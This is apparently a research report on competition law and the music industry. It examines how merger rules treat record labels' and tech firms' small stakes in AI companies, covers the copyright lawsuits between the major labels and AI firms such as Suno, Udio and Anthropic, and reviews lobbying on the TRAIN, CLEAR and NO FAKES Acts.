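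Google had a larger stake in Anthropic and a right to consult Anthropic's managers about significant business issues. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that such a right could contribute to material influence but did not think it was enough in this case. Google's shares had no votes, other investors had similar rights and possibly different interests, and the documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold and *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found no product of which the two companies supplied 25% in the UK.

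### What has happened to the stakes since

These investments have grown a great deal since the FTC stopped collecting documents. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Unless Microsoft has bought more shares, its percentage will have shrunk as OpenAI issued shares to later investors, including Amazon. According to court filings reported in early 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will eventually make it easier for Amazon and Google to sell their shares in the company.

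According to press reports, the FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that goes well beyond its OpenAI stake, covering its cloud, software and AI businesses.

After winning a case against Google over its search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the judge in November 2024 to make Google give up its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would damage its ability to compete. The department dropped the request in March 2025, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. A forced sale can hurt the company it is meant to make independent, especially if that company still needs the owner's money.

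### How US law treats small stakes

US merger law sets no minimum shareholding. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, as published by GovInfo, forbids a company from acquiring "the whole or any part" of another's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The same section, as set out in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), exempts shares bought "solely for investment", unless the owner uses them to reduce competition, by voting or otherwise.

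In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), the Supreme Court applied these rules to a supplier's stake in its customer. The chemical company du Pont had bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. By the late 1940s, du Pont was supplying about two-thirds of General Motors' paints and finishes, and around half of its fabrics in some years. General Motors made roughly half of America's cars, so du Pont's competitors had lost much of their potential market.

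The majority held that du Pont had not bought the shares solely for investment, because it had used them to gain an advantage in selling to General Motors. The government did not have to prove that anyone had behaved dishonestly or that du Pont controlled General Motors. It could wait until 1949 to sue because the judges could consider the danger to competition at the time of the lawsuit. Two justices dissented in 1957 because they thought du Pont had won most of its sales through quality and service. In 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to dispose of all its General Motors shares.

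Under the *du Pont* ruling, US authorities don't face the limit that stopped the CMA from examining Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. They could let a label's stake in a tiny AI start-up pass and still challenge it ten years later if the start-up had become dominant by then. The comparison with labels is weaker in other respects. General Motors' other shares were widely spread, so du Pont's 23% stake brought a lot of influence, while labels' stakes in AI firms are probably a few per cent at most. Du Pont's competitors were harmed by losing a customer, as would happen if a song generator promoted its part-owner's music over other labels', whereas the foreclosure model concerns a label that denies its recordings to the generator's competitors.

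The investment exception is hard to apply to that kind of refusal. A label can refuse without voting its shares, so one could argue that it has not used them at all. The better argument against the label concerns its reason for buying them. If internal papers showed that it wanted the shares to strengthen a commercial partnership, it could hardly claim to have bought them solely for investment. A label that bought a few shares in an ordinary funding round, with no such plan, would have a much stronger defence.

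In their December 2023 merger guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department explained how they assess partial ownership. They look at whether an investor can influence the company, whether a share of the profits gives the investor less reason to compete, and whether the investor receives confidential information. The guidelines also cover mergers that let a company restrict rivals' access to something they need, which is the main concern about labels. In February 2025 Ferguson told FTC staff that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. The agencies can rewrite them without Congress, but guidelines do not bind judges, and a rewrite would not change section 7.

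A lawsuit by Texas and other states is testing how the investment exception applies to much larger holdings. The states accuse the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, but the ruling does not show that the fund managers did this.

### Control in the EU, influence in Germany

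EU merger law covers an investment only if it gives the investor lasting control of a company, defined as the ability to exercise "decisive influence". Many large stakes do not meet this test. In 2007 the European Commission blocked the airline Ryanair from taking over its rival Aer Lingus, but it could not make Ryanair sell the minority stake it already owned, which grew to nearly 30%. The UK authorities later found that the stake gave Ryanair material influence, and in 2013 they ordered Ryanair to reduce it to 5%.

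Microsoft's investment in OpenAI avoided EU merger review for a similar reason. Fortune (2024) reported that regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. In 2014 the Commission proposed extending its powers to some minority stakes, but later dropped the idea.

The Commission can still punish companies under EU law for how they use a small stake. In June 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in total for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. Delivery Hero owned a minority of Glovo at the time, and the Commission found that the stake had helped them collude. The case is a more realistic warning to the three labels that own shares in Stability than most merger cases are, because confidential information about one label's licences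 could reach another through Stability even if none of them controls it.

Under German merger law, buying 25% of a company's shares or votes counts as a merger even if it brings no control. A smaller stake also counts if it brings "competitively significant influence", for instance through a board seat or a veto. In November 2023 the German competition authority said that Microsoft's first investment had given it such influence over OpenAI. The authority could not review the investment because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany at the time. The UK authority's test was also broad enough to cover Microsoft's stake, but the authority was unable to apply it when Microsoft bought the shares.

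### Comcast's stake in Hulu

An authority concerned about a stake can impose conditions on the owner instead of ordering a sale. In 2011 the cable company Comcast took control of NBCUniversal, which owned about a third of the streaming service Hulu. Hulu gave people a reason to cancel their cable subscriptions, so Comcast had an incentive to hold it back. In a settlement with the Justice Department, Comcast kept the shares but gave up its votes, board seats and access to Hulu's confidential information. It also had to keep supplying Hulu with programmes, on a scale comparable to that of Hulu's other media owners.

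The settlement removed Comcast's influence over Hulu but let it keep a share of Hulu's profit, which by itself gave Comcast a mild reason to want Hulu to succeed. This is a sensible remedy when influence is the problem.

Two years later, Hulu's other main owners, Disney and 21st Century Fox, put the company up for sale and then changed their minds. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Comcast had encouraged them to keep it by promising to help make Hulu a national streaming service for the cable industry. The newspaper also reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Comcast had complied with the settlement. No court found a violation. If the report was right, Comcast influenced Hulu's future without casting a vote, by offering something valuable to the owners who could vote.

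If a Hulu-style remedy were applied to a label, the duty to supply would be the more useful part. But an authority that required the label to license its partner's competitors on comparable terms would have to decide what "comparable" meant for services that use music in different ways. That would be harder than checking who sits on a board.

### Applying the rules to a label

If a label owned 2% of an AI music firm, with no board seat or special rights, EU merger law would not apply, and the German and UK tests almost certainly would not be met. The CMA rarely examines stakes below 15%, and it dismissed a stake of less than 1% in Mistral. In the US, Section 7 would apply in principle, but the authority would have to show that the stake was likely to harm competition and that the label had not bought it solely for investment.

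In the hypothetical example from economic theory, owning more than 2.5% of the favoured AI firm changed whether the label would refuse a licence. A stake can therefore change a firm's behaviour even when it is far smaller than those that interest most merger authorities. But the major record labels held about 5% of Spotify and still licensed its rivals, so an authority that investigated every such stake would probably waste most of its time.

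A competition authority might not hear about such a stake. In 2026, US companies must report share purchases in advance only if they are worth more than about $130 million. Stability AI raised $76 million from all its investors in August, so the labels' purchases in that round fell well below the threshold. A label could have received about 5% of Suno at its November 2025 valuation without reaching the threshold. Purchases of up to 10% of a company's voting shares are also exempt if the buyer wants them solely for investment. According to FTC staff, five large technology companies completed 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they had not reported under these rules.

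Fewer merger rules cover a licence without shares than a small stake, even though the licence may give a label more influence. Udio stopped all downloads as part of its deal with Universal, a bigger change to its business than a 2% shareholder could normally impose.

| Rule | Does it reach a passive 2% stake? | Does it reach a licence with no shares? |
|---|---|---|
| US Clayton Act, section 7 | Yes, unless the label bought it solely for investment | Usually not, unless the licence is exclusive |
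| US advance reporting | Only above the value threshold, and with an exemption for investments | Usually not |
| UK merger law | Only if other ties add up to material influence | Yes, if it makes the AI firm dependent enough on the label |
| EU merger law | No | No, unless the contract gives the label lasting control |
| German merger law | Only if other rights bring significant influence | Usually not |
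| Laws on agreements and monopolies | Yes, if companies use it to collude | Yes, if its terms restrict competition |

The UK test is the main exception among the merger rules. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a commercial agreement can create material influence even if neither company buys shares in the other. The CMA would ask whether the AI firm depended on the label so heavily that the label could steer its main commercial decisions. Udio has licences from both Universal and Warner, which makes it less dependent on either. But if each can block downloads, having a second licensor gives Udio little freedom to offer them.

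Udio may also be too small for a UK review. Since January 2025, however, the CMA has been able to review some deals in which only one company is large. That company must supply at least a third of some product in the UK and have UK sales of more than £350 million, while the other needs only a connection to the country. A big label might qualify as the large company, and Stability would have the connection because it was founded in London. The label would still need material influence over Stability.

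Outside merger law, US and EU rules on anticompetitive agreements apply whether or not anyone owns shares. They could cover a promise not to license an AI firm's competitors, or a most-favoured-nation clause that spread the same restrictions across the industry. They do much less to stop a label from deciding on its own to refuse a licence, which is the kind of refusal the foreclosure model predicts. US courts rarely make a company deal with a competitor or customer, and EU courts require copyright owners to grant licences only in exceptional circumstances.

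No competition authority appears to have announced a review of the labels' deals with Udio, Suno, Klay or Stability. US investigations are often confidential, so one may be under way. The Justice Department investigated the labels' own online services from 2001 to 2003. The main public challenge on competition grounds so far comes from Suno, which has accused the labels in court of misusing their copyrights.

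Authorities have shown more interest when a label buys a whole company. In November 2025 the European Commission objected to Universal's plan to buy Downtown Music, because Downtown's royalty service, Curve, held sensitive data about competing labels. Warner's purchase of Sureel raises a similar concern, which an authority can investigate under ordinary merger rules. The labels' shares in Stability could also allow similar information to pass between competitors, but the purchase was too small to require reporting under US law.

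## Lawsuits after the deals: AI firms, labels and musicians

A music company that licenses its music to an AI firm or owns shares in one may become less willing to hold AI firms to account. If so, it should sue its partners less, and perhaps other AI firms too. Court records can test this fairly directly, because American lawsuits are public even when the settlements are secret. The table covers the three major music companies, including their publishing companies, and five AI firms that at least one of them has licensed music to, bought a stake in or sued.

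| Major | AI firm | Licence or partnership | Shares | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Udio | Yes, October 2025 | Undisclosed | Dropped |
| Universal | Suno | None | None known | Continued; second suit begun September 2026 |
| Universal | Klay | Yes | Undisclosed | None |
| Universal | Stability AI | Yes | Yes, August 2026 | None |
| Universal | Anthropic | None | None known | 2023 suit continued; second begun January 2026 |
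| Sony | Udio | None | None known | Continued; second suit begun July 2026 |
| Sony | Suno | None | None known | Continued; second suit begun September 2026 |
| Sony | Klay | Yes | Undisclosed | None |
| Sony | Stability AI | None announced | Yes, August 2026 | None |
| Sony | Anthropic | None | None known | Begun August 2026 |
| Warner | Udio | Yes, November 2025 | Undisclosed | Dropped |
| Warner | Suno | Yes, November 2025 | Undisclosed | Dropped |
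| Warner | Klay | Yes | Undisclosed | None |
| Warner | Stability AI | Yes | Yes, August 2026 | None |
| Warner | Anthropic | None | None known | Begun August 2026 |

In nine of the fifteen rows, the music company has a licence, a partnership or shares, and is not suing the AI firm. In the other six, it has no such tie and is suing.

This neat pattern proves less than it seems to. Three of the nine rows without an active dispute are that way because the label settled a lawsuit, and Klay asked for licences before anyone had a reason to sue it. The table also can't separate the effect of shares from the effect of licences. Sony is the only major known to own shares in an AI firm, Stability, without also having a licence or partnership with it, and Sony doesn't appear to have accused Stability of copying its music.

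### Universal and Sony sue Suno twice

Universal and Sony stayed in the 2024 case against Suno after Warner left, and have since greatly expanded their claims. Their first complaint named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. Once they had access to the training data, they used an audio-matching service to identify about 61,000 more.

In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to let Universal and Sony labels add more recordings to their two-year-old case against Suno, but suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one on 18 September, covering 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

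In the first case, Saylor did let the labels add a claim about how Suno obtained its music. They allege that Suno got around YouTube's technical protection to do "stream ripping", which means saving a stream as a permanent file. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube with the free program YT-DLP. Suno denies that this was illegal. Like the similar claim against Udio, this one could succeed even if the training itself was fair use.

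The labels filed the amended complaint on 25 August, the day Stability announced that both had bought shares in it. The timing is probably a coincidence, even though Stability competes with Suno. The labels had been trying to add the YouTube claim since September 2025, and Saylor gave them permission only a week before they filed. The shares would also be a weak motive. If Suno's closure made Stability worth $100 million more, a label with 2% of Stability would gain $2 million.

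The lawsuits could bring in far more. At the US maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would be $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202, well above Suno's June 2026 valuation of $5.4 billion. For the larger number of recordings, Suno would owe only about $45 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, or about $181 million at the $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid for pirated books. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) interprets the attempt to add recordings as pressure on Suno to settle, take licences and change its business.

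The second suit is also awkward for Warner. Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its v6 models on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Suno developed those models with Warner and BMG, so two majors are now challenging a product that should earn money for the third. Warner would lose income if the court stopped Suno from offering v6. Universal and Sony have not sued Warner itself, whereas Universal and EMI did sue Bertelsmann over Napster. A company that only licenses its music to a service is harder to sue than one that finances it.

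A decision is a long way off. In December 2025, the deadline for asking the judge to rule on fair use without a trial was August 2026, but it has since moved to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno wants the second suit to wait for that ruling, and Saylor had already said that a parallel case could wait. A pause would save both sides money, but the possible $9 billion bill would still worry potential investors in Suno.

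### Sony against Udio, and all three majors against Anthropic

Sony is the only major label without a licensing deal with Udio, and its lawsuit against Udio has followed a similar course. In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony pursue a stream-ripping claim. He later refused to let it add more than 30,000 recordings to the case, and in July Sony filed a second suit (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* describes Sony as betting that a court ruling will set the industry's standard, while Universal and Warner chose partnerships.

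Sony, however, has both sued AI firms and made deals with them. It licensed Klay and bought shares in Stability while suing Udio and Suno. It may simply have disliked the terms those two offered.

The suits against Anthropic concern songs rather than recordings. Universal and two other publishers sued in 2023 over the lyrics of more than 500 songs, and in January 2026 Universal joined a second suit, which seeks about $3 billion. Sony's and Warner's publishing companies sued in August 2026. According to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*, they accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music by scraping websites, using existing datasets and scanning printed copies.

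Warner's part in the suit against Anthropic is the best evidence that AI deals have not made a label generally reluctant to sue AI firms. By August 2026 Warner had settled with both song generators and expected to make money from them, including a share of Suno's revenue. A ruling for Warner that training on unlicensed lyrics is not fair use would help Universal and Sony in their case against Suno, but Warner sued anyway. It may have reckoned that Suno's licensed models would survive such a ruling, or that payment from Anthropic was worth the risk to Suno.

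### Plaintiffs without deals

Several other music organisations have sued AI firms with which they have no known deal. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued Suno in January 2025 over songs it said closely resembled well-known hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". It won in Munich in July 2026. German law has no general fair use defence, so the ruling does not settle the main question in the American cases. GEMA's Danish counterpart, Koda, sued Suno in November 2025. SOCAN, which collects royalties in Canada, and Round Hill, an American owner of song rights, have also sued AI firms.

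On 21 October 2026, the music company Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 songs and also sued Anthropic, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). Companies that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued Suno in early November, according to Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026).

Independent artists are also suing on their own behalf, through proposed class actions against both generators. In August, Saylor let most of the one against Suno proceed. The singer Jason Isbell and several others have proposed another class action against Suno. They accuse it of exploiting the attributes that identify a musician, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. That claim is closer to what performers fear from AI than the major labels' claims about copying recordings.

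Suno faced more plaintiffs in late 2026 than when Warner settled with it a year earlier. Some might have sued even without that settlement. But a settlement can attract lawsuits, because other rights holders learn that the company will pay. Suno also raised $400 million between the two dates, which made it a more attractive target.

### Suno accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights

Suno's answer to the majors contains a counter-accusation that bears on competition. Copyright misuse is a defence for someone accused of infringement. In its September 2026 answer, Suno (2026) sets out three ways to prove it:

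- The copyright owner broke competition law.
- The owner illegally extended its monopoly in some other way.
- The owner violated the public policy behind copyright.

If the misuse defence succeeds, the owner cannot enforce the misused copyrights until the misuse ends. The defendant does not have to show that the misuse harmed it. In a 1990 case, an appeals court refused to let an American software company enforce its copyright against a firm that had copied its software, because the company had made customers promise not to develop competing programs for 99 years. The defence succeeded even though the firm had never made that promise. A major label that misused its copyrights might therefore lose the power to sue over thousands of recordings until it changed its conduct.

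Suno supports this serious charge with one sentence. It alleges "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party suspects but can't yet prove, that the labels are restricting competition and illegally extending their monopoly over making and selling music. Suno does not identify a contract, a meeting or a refused licence in its answer. It has used the same wording since August 2024, as Music Business Worldwide points out, so the defence predates all of the labels' settlements with AI firms. Suno repeated the defence a week after the Stability investment but did not add the labels' new shares in that company to it.

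In arguments over evidence, Suno has said it suspects that the labels used their catalogues to make other companies accept "no AI" terms, and that they might jointly refuse to deal with AI firms. It asked for internal documents about those terms and about failed licensing talks. A magistrate judge denied the request in April 2026 (Levenson, 2026, *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes*). He called Suno's misuse theory "legally tenuous" because the appeals court that covers Massachusetts has never accepted misuse as a defence. He also thought the AI licences that Universal and Sony had already signed were strong evidence against an "anti-AI blockade".

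The licences are good evidence against a boycott of all AI firms, but much weaker evidence that labels aren't favouring the firms they part-own. Economic theory predicts that a part-owner will license its own partner and refuse that partner's competitors, and a label doing this would still have signed licences to show the judge. If other judges reason as Levenson did, each deal a label makes will help protect it from accusations that it abuses its copyrights.

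Suno has since sought testimony from Apple about its current licensing talks with Universal and Sony, and about whether Apple has considered running its music service without either label's catalogue. Apple objected, and the court set a hearing for 1 December, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026). Universal has already told its shareholders that it negotiated terms with streaming platforms to limit AI music, so proof that the labels had coordinated their demands would matter much more than further proof that such terms exist.

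Settlements can also end this kind of complaint. In its first answer to the majors, Udio (2024) objected that they "collectively dominate the music industry". Universal and Warner are now its partners, and Udio pleads misuse only against Sony. Udio is among the companies best placed to know whether Universal or Warner has done something anticompetitive, but it no longer has much reason to raise the matter in court.

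Music publishers sued X, Elon Musk's social network, in 2023 because its users posted songs without licences. In January 2026 X sued the publishers' US trade association and 18 publishers, including the major labels' publishing companies, under competition law. It alleged that they had sent it takedown notices in bulk to force it to buy licences from all of them together instead of negotiating with each one.

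X stood to gain more from competition law than Suno does from misuse, because a plaintiff who wins a competition suit can collect three times its losses, but X had to show that the publishers' conduct had harmed it. The suit ended without a trial in July 2026, six months after X filed it, so it produced no trial evidence that Suno could use about how music companies cooperate. Suno has so far alleged much less than X did.

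### The musicians' union sues the labels

The American Federation of Musicians, whose members include many session players, sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026. Session players usually receive a fee for a recording and have no royalty contract with the label. The union's agreement with the labels partly makes up for this with a "new use" clause. When a label licenses a recording for a purpose the agreement does not cover, it has to tell the union and pay the musicians who played on it.

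The US musicians' union argues that training an AI model is a new use. It accuses Universal and Warner of failing to tell it which recordings their deals with Udio covered, and of failing to make sure that the musicians on those recordings got paid, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026). It accuses Warner of the same breaches in its deal with Suno. The union claims that thousands of the licensed recordings fall under its agreement.

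In August the labels asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss the case. They argued that the agreement sets no rate of pay for AI training, so the union should negotiate one instead of suing. The union replied in September that the labels had sued Suno and Udio in the name of human musicians, then made their own deals and claimed that those musicians were owed nothing. Ramos was considering the motion in mid-September, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026).

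The labels' argument about the amount is reasonable, since a judge is poorly placed to set a rate for something nobody had priced before. But it does not explain why they could keep the list of recordings from the union, which could hardly negotiate a fair payment without it. The union's point about hypocrisy has little to do with what the clause means, though it is good publicity.

Houghton's claim that the labels keep all the proceeds of such deals, including equity stakes, is too strong. Warner has promised artists and songwriters part of the money from Suno, and neither label has confirmed receiving shares.

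If a label received shares, the clause might protect musicians better than ordinary recording contracts do. The rap duo Black Sheep lost its claim to Universal's Spotify shares because its contract covered only money attributable to its own recordings. As the union describes the clause, the label owes a payment because someone used the recording in a new way, so it would still owe that payment if it took shares instead of royalties.

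If a licence covered 50,000 recordings with an average of ten union musicians on each, even a fee of $10 per musician per recording would cost the label $5 million.

If Ramos lets the case continue, the union can demand documents, which could include the contracts with Suno and Udio and the list of recordings each firm received. These documents would probably show whether the labels took any shares. In the Suno case, Levenson refused to let Universal and Sony see Warner's settlement because he thought it only marginally relevant and feared that disclosure would discourage other settlements. The union has a better argument for seeing the contracts because its whole case is about what the labels licensed and for what purpose.

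The public might still learn very little. Courts usually let companies mark commercial documents as confidential, and Universal and Sony have already given Suno copies of some of their AI licences on that basis. If Universal's contract with Udio is among them, Suno's lawyers may know whether Universal owns part of Udio, but they can't disclose it. A judge's ruling or a trial would be more likely to make the main terms public. If the union settles, the terms might stay secret.

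### Has the pressure fallen, moved or turned into bargaining?

Legal pressure on AI firms has clearly fallen where a label signed a deal, but the three majors together are suing over far more music than they were before the deals. In June 2024 each major was suing both Suno and Udio, and three of those six disputes have ended. The change is large for Udio, which now faces only Sony, although Sony has increased its demands. For Suno, the loss of one opponent probably matters less than the 60,000 recordings that the other two have added. The majors had not sued Anthropic over music until 2023, and all three are suing it now.

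A second reading, that the labels now direct their lawsuits at their partners' unlicensed competitors, fits most of the cases poorly. Universal's conduct seems to fit, since it licensed Udio and then sued Suno again, but it had sued both on the same day in 2024 and stopped suing Udio when Udio agreed to its terms. Sony is suing two firms that have licences from other majors, and its second suit against Udio would hurt a partner of Universal and Warner. Warner has licensed both Suno and Udio and has not announced a suit against any of their unlicensed rivals. Its suit against Anthropic does not obviously help Suno or Udio, because Claude is not a song generator.

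The suits are best explained as mostly a way of bargaining over licences. WBUR (2026) reported in February that Suno and Udio were negotiating with labels while defending themselves against the labels' suits. Each time a major reached a licence with one of them, it dropped its suit against that firm. BMG, which had not sued, got a licence from Suno in August 2026 that also covered past use of its music. The bigger companies' lawsuits may have helped BMG, because Suno could see what a refusal might cost. On this view, a label sues to raise the price of its licence, and a shareholding is at most one of the ways the AI firm pays.

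Bargaining doesn't fully explain the lawsuits. A plaintiff that only wanted a licence would prefer a quick settlement, but Sony has spent more than two years on the Udio case. It may want a precedent, which would be worth money in every later negotiation. Events before June 2027 should help to show which motive matters more. If Universal and Sony settle with Suno shortly before the judge can rule on fair use, they were probably after a licence. If they turn down a good offer and insist on a ruling, they care more about setting a precedent.

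Labels can also hold an AI firm to account through bargaining, at least on copyright. Bargaining led Suno to retire its old models and begin paying some rights holders. But the label decides what to ask for, and it may prefer to protect its royalties with a download ban rather than have copied recordings deleted.

### What the settlements leave undecided

When Warner settled with Suno, it gave up its chance of a ruling on whether Suno had trained legally on Warner's recordings. The settlement sets no precedent for other cases, and it is little use as a guide to price because its terms are secret. Universal and Sony wanted to see the terms partly to learn the price. They argued that Warner had licensed future training as well as settling old claims, so the fee would indicate what such training is worth to Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement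 terms away from UMG*. Suno replied that companies settle out of fear of losing, so the fee is a poor measure of market value.

If two major labels cannot easily find out what Warner received, an independent musician has little chance of doing so. Not knowing makes it harder to judge an offer, and it could also weaken a lawsuit. Market effect is one of the fair use factors, so proof that AI firms pay for training could help a plaintiff. Plaintiffs can cite the publicly announced licences, but not the sums paid.

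The labels' continuing lawsuits have helped musicians without deals. When Judge Saylor allowed the independent artists' stream-ripping claim against Suno, he relied on his ruling two days earlier in Universal and Sony's case. Judge Hellerstein also followed his earlier ruling in Sony's case when he allowed independent musicians' claim against Udio, writing that he saw "no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony" (quoted in MLex, *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians*, 2026). If Sony had settled with Udio in 2025, those musicians would have had to win the argument without the Sony ruling and pay for it themselves.

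Universal and Sony's case against Suno helps musicians only on the questions the labels choose to raise. The labels object to Suno's copying for training and argue that AI songs take listeners and royalties from human ones, but they do not claim that Suno's songs themselves infringe their copyrights. Their case will give little help to a songwriter who thinks Suno has produced a near-copy of her song, or to a singer who objects to an imitation of her voice.

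Musicians also share the risk of a defeat. If Saylor decides in 2027 that Suno's training was fair use, his ruling will not bind other judges, but AI firms will cite it. Suno could then renew its licences on cheaper terms or let them lapse, and musicians who had waited for a ruling would have less bargaining power. Warner would still keep what it had already received.

If Universal and Sony settle first, a ruling will depend on Reservoir, the owners of the Presley and Eminem rights, and the proposed class actions. Reservoir can probably afford a long case. The class actions depend on law firms that advance the costs in return for a share of any award, and on a judge agreeing that thousands of musicians have enough in common to sue together. Some of these plaintiffs may also accept a licence or a payment before the judge rules, and Suno has a strong incentive to offer the best terms to whoever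 has the strongest case.

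## Lobbying and regulatory capture: the policy record and interviews

Even if the strongest plaintiffs keep settling before a judge can rule, Congress could still decide whether AI developers need a licence to train on music, though it has not done so. Rights holders and AI firms have mostly lobbied on opposite sides of the question, but economic theory predicts that a label will move closer to an AI firm's position once the two are partners. This could be tested by comparing Universal's lobbying positions before and after October 2025, when it settled with Udio.

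The check has to rely mainly on public statements and endorsements, because US lobbying reports give a company's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took. But a company can endorse a bill in public and do nothing to help it pass.

### What rights holders asked for before the deals

In early 2025 the White House invited ideas for a national AI plan. The labels' trade group, the RIAA (2025), replied in March with nine other organisations, including independent labels, music publishers and unions. They wanted AI developers to license training material before releasing a system, at prices negotiated without government involvement. They thought existing US copyright law was good enough, and asked the government to oppose foreign laws that let developers copy works for training without permission. They also wanted developers to keep records of their training material,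 publish summaries of it and label AI-generated output.

The groups cited OpenAI's licences with News Corp, the Financial Times and others as proof that developers can pay. Each new deal helps rights holders argue that licensing is practical, but it also helps their opponents argue that the market is working and Congress need not intervene.

The ten groups agreed that developers need permission, but disagreed about who must give it. They asked for licences from "all rights holders", a phrase that often leaves out the musicians who played on a recording. The American Federation of Musicians signed the submission alongside the RIAA, and 15 months later it sued Universal and Warner over their AI licences. The disagreement existed before those deals, which made it visible.

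October 2025 is too late a dividing line for news publishers, because Axel Springer and News Corp had both signed licensing deals with OpenAI by May 2024. In March 2025 the publishers' trade group, the News/Media Alliance (2025), told the White House that it wanted respect for intellectual property, voluntary licensing, transparency and fair competition. The early deals had evidently not stopped the group from lobbying, although members without deals would have had good reason to want it to continue.

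### Disclosure of training data

The TRAIN Act would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their work. According to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), an owner who swore to a good-faith belief that this had happened could get a subpoena, a legal order to hand over the relevant records. A developer that ignored the subpoena would not be fined, but a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it could show otherwise.

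Universal, Warner and the RIAA endorsed the bill in July 2025, according to *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025). By the time the House version appeared in January 2026, both labels had settled with Udio, and Warner had also settled with Suno. The list of supporters from Congresswoman Madeleine Dean's office included the RIAA but neither label.

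That probably wasn't a retreat. The music publishers' trade group and the songwriters' society ASCAP were also missing from the House list, and both endorsed another disclosure bill a month later. Welch's one-page summary of his bill names Warner but omits Universal, so congressional staff may not compile these lists very carefully. Sony, which has settled with neither song generator, was on none of the lists.

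The other disclosure bill, the CLEAR Act, goes further. At least 30 days before releasing a model commercially, developers would have to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they had used, and copyright owners could sue those that didn't, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026). The RIAA backed the bill in February 2026, after the deals. The Music Artist Coalition said the bill would create a public database where artists could look up their work, in *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis’ Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Senator Adam Schiff's office.

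The RIAA's support is fairly good evidence that the deals haven't changed its position on disclosure. If the notices must cover licensed works, musicians could use the database to see which recordings Universal and Warner had supplied to AI firms. The musicians' union is suing those two labels partly to get that information.

Neither Disney nor the film studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association, is among the named supporters of the TRAIN Act or the CLEAR Act. Disney's deal with OpenAI can't explain their absence, because they were already missing in July 2025, five months before Disney announced the deal. One possible reason is that the association's members include the film studio of Amazon, which develops AI models and has invested in Anthropic since 2023.

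### Who gains from a rule that licensed firms can meet

The CLEAR Act's supporters also include Bria, an AI company that says it trains only on licensed content. Bria told Schiff's office that the bill puts the burden "where it belongs – on developers". Bria is a developer too, but it could publish its list of works without inviting lawsuits. A rival that had copied the same kind of material without permission would be identifying works whose owners might sue it.

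This is close to the bootlegger's role in Yandle's theory, though it doesn't make the bill a bad one. A disclosure rule is supposed to be harder on companies that copied without permission, but it becomes a problem if it also keeps out honest newcomers. Suppose it costs $1 million to trace and list every work in a large training set. A generator with 2 million subscribers would pay 50 cents per subscriber, while a newcomer with 20,000 would pay $50. Congress could reduce the difference by exempting small developers or letting them file simpler notices. The TRAIN Act is easier on newcomers because a developer has to produce records only when somebody asks for them.

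Schiff's office quoted none of the labels' AI partners (Udio, Suno, Klay and Stability AI) among the CLEAR Act's supporters. Suno and Udio had good reason not to support the bill, since other labels were still suing them over their earlier models. The alliance that theory predicts between a label and its licensed partner has not publicly formed around disclosure. The prediction would be much more plausible if Suno settled its remaining lawsuits and then campaigned for the bill.

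### The NO FAKES Act

Labels and AI developers do agree on the NO FAKES Act. It would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness and require online platforms to remove unlicensed imitations, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, lists all three major labels, Disney, the Motion Picture Association, OpenAI, YouTube, IBM and TikTok among the bill's supporters in 2026.

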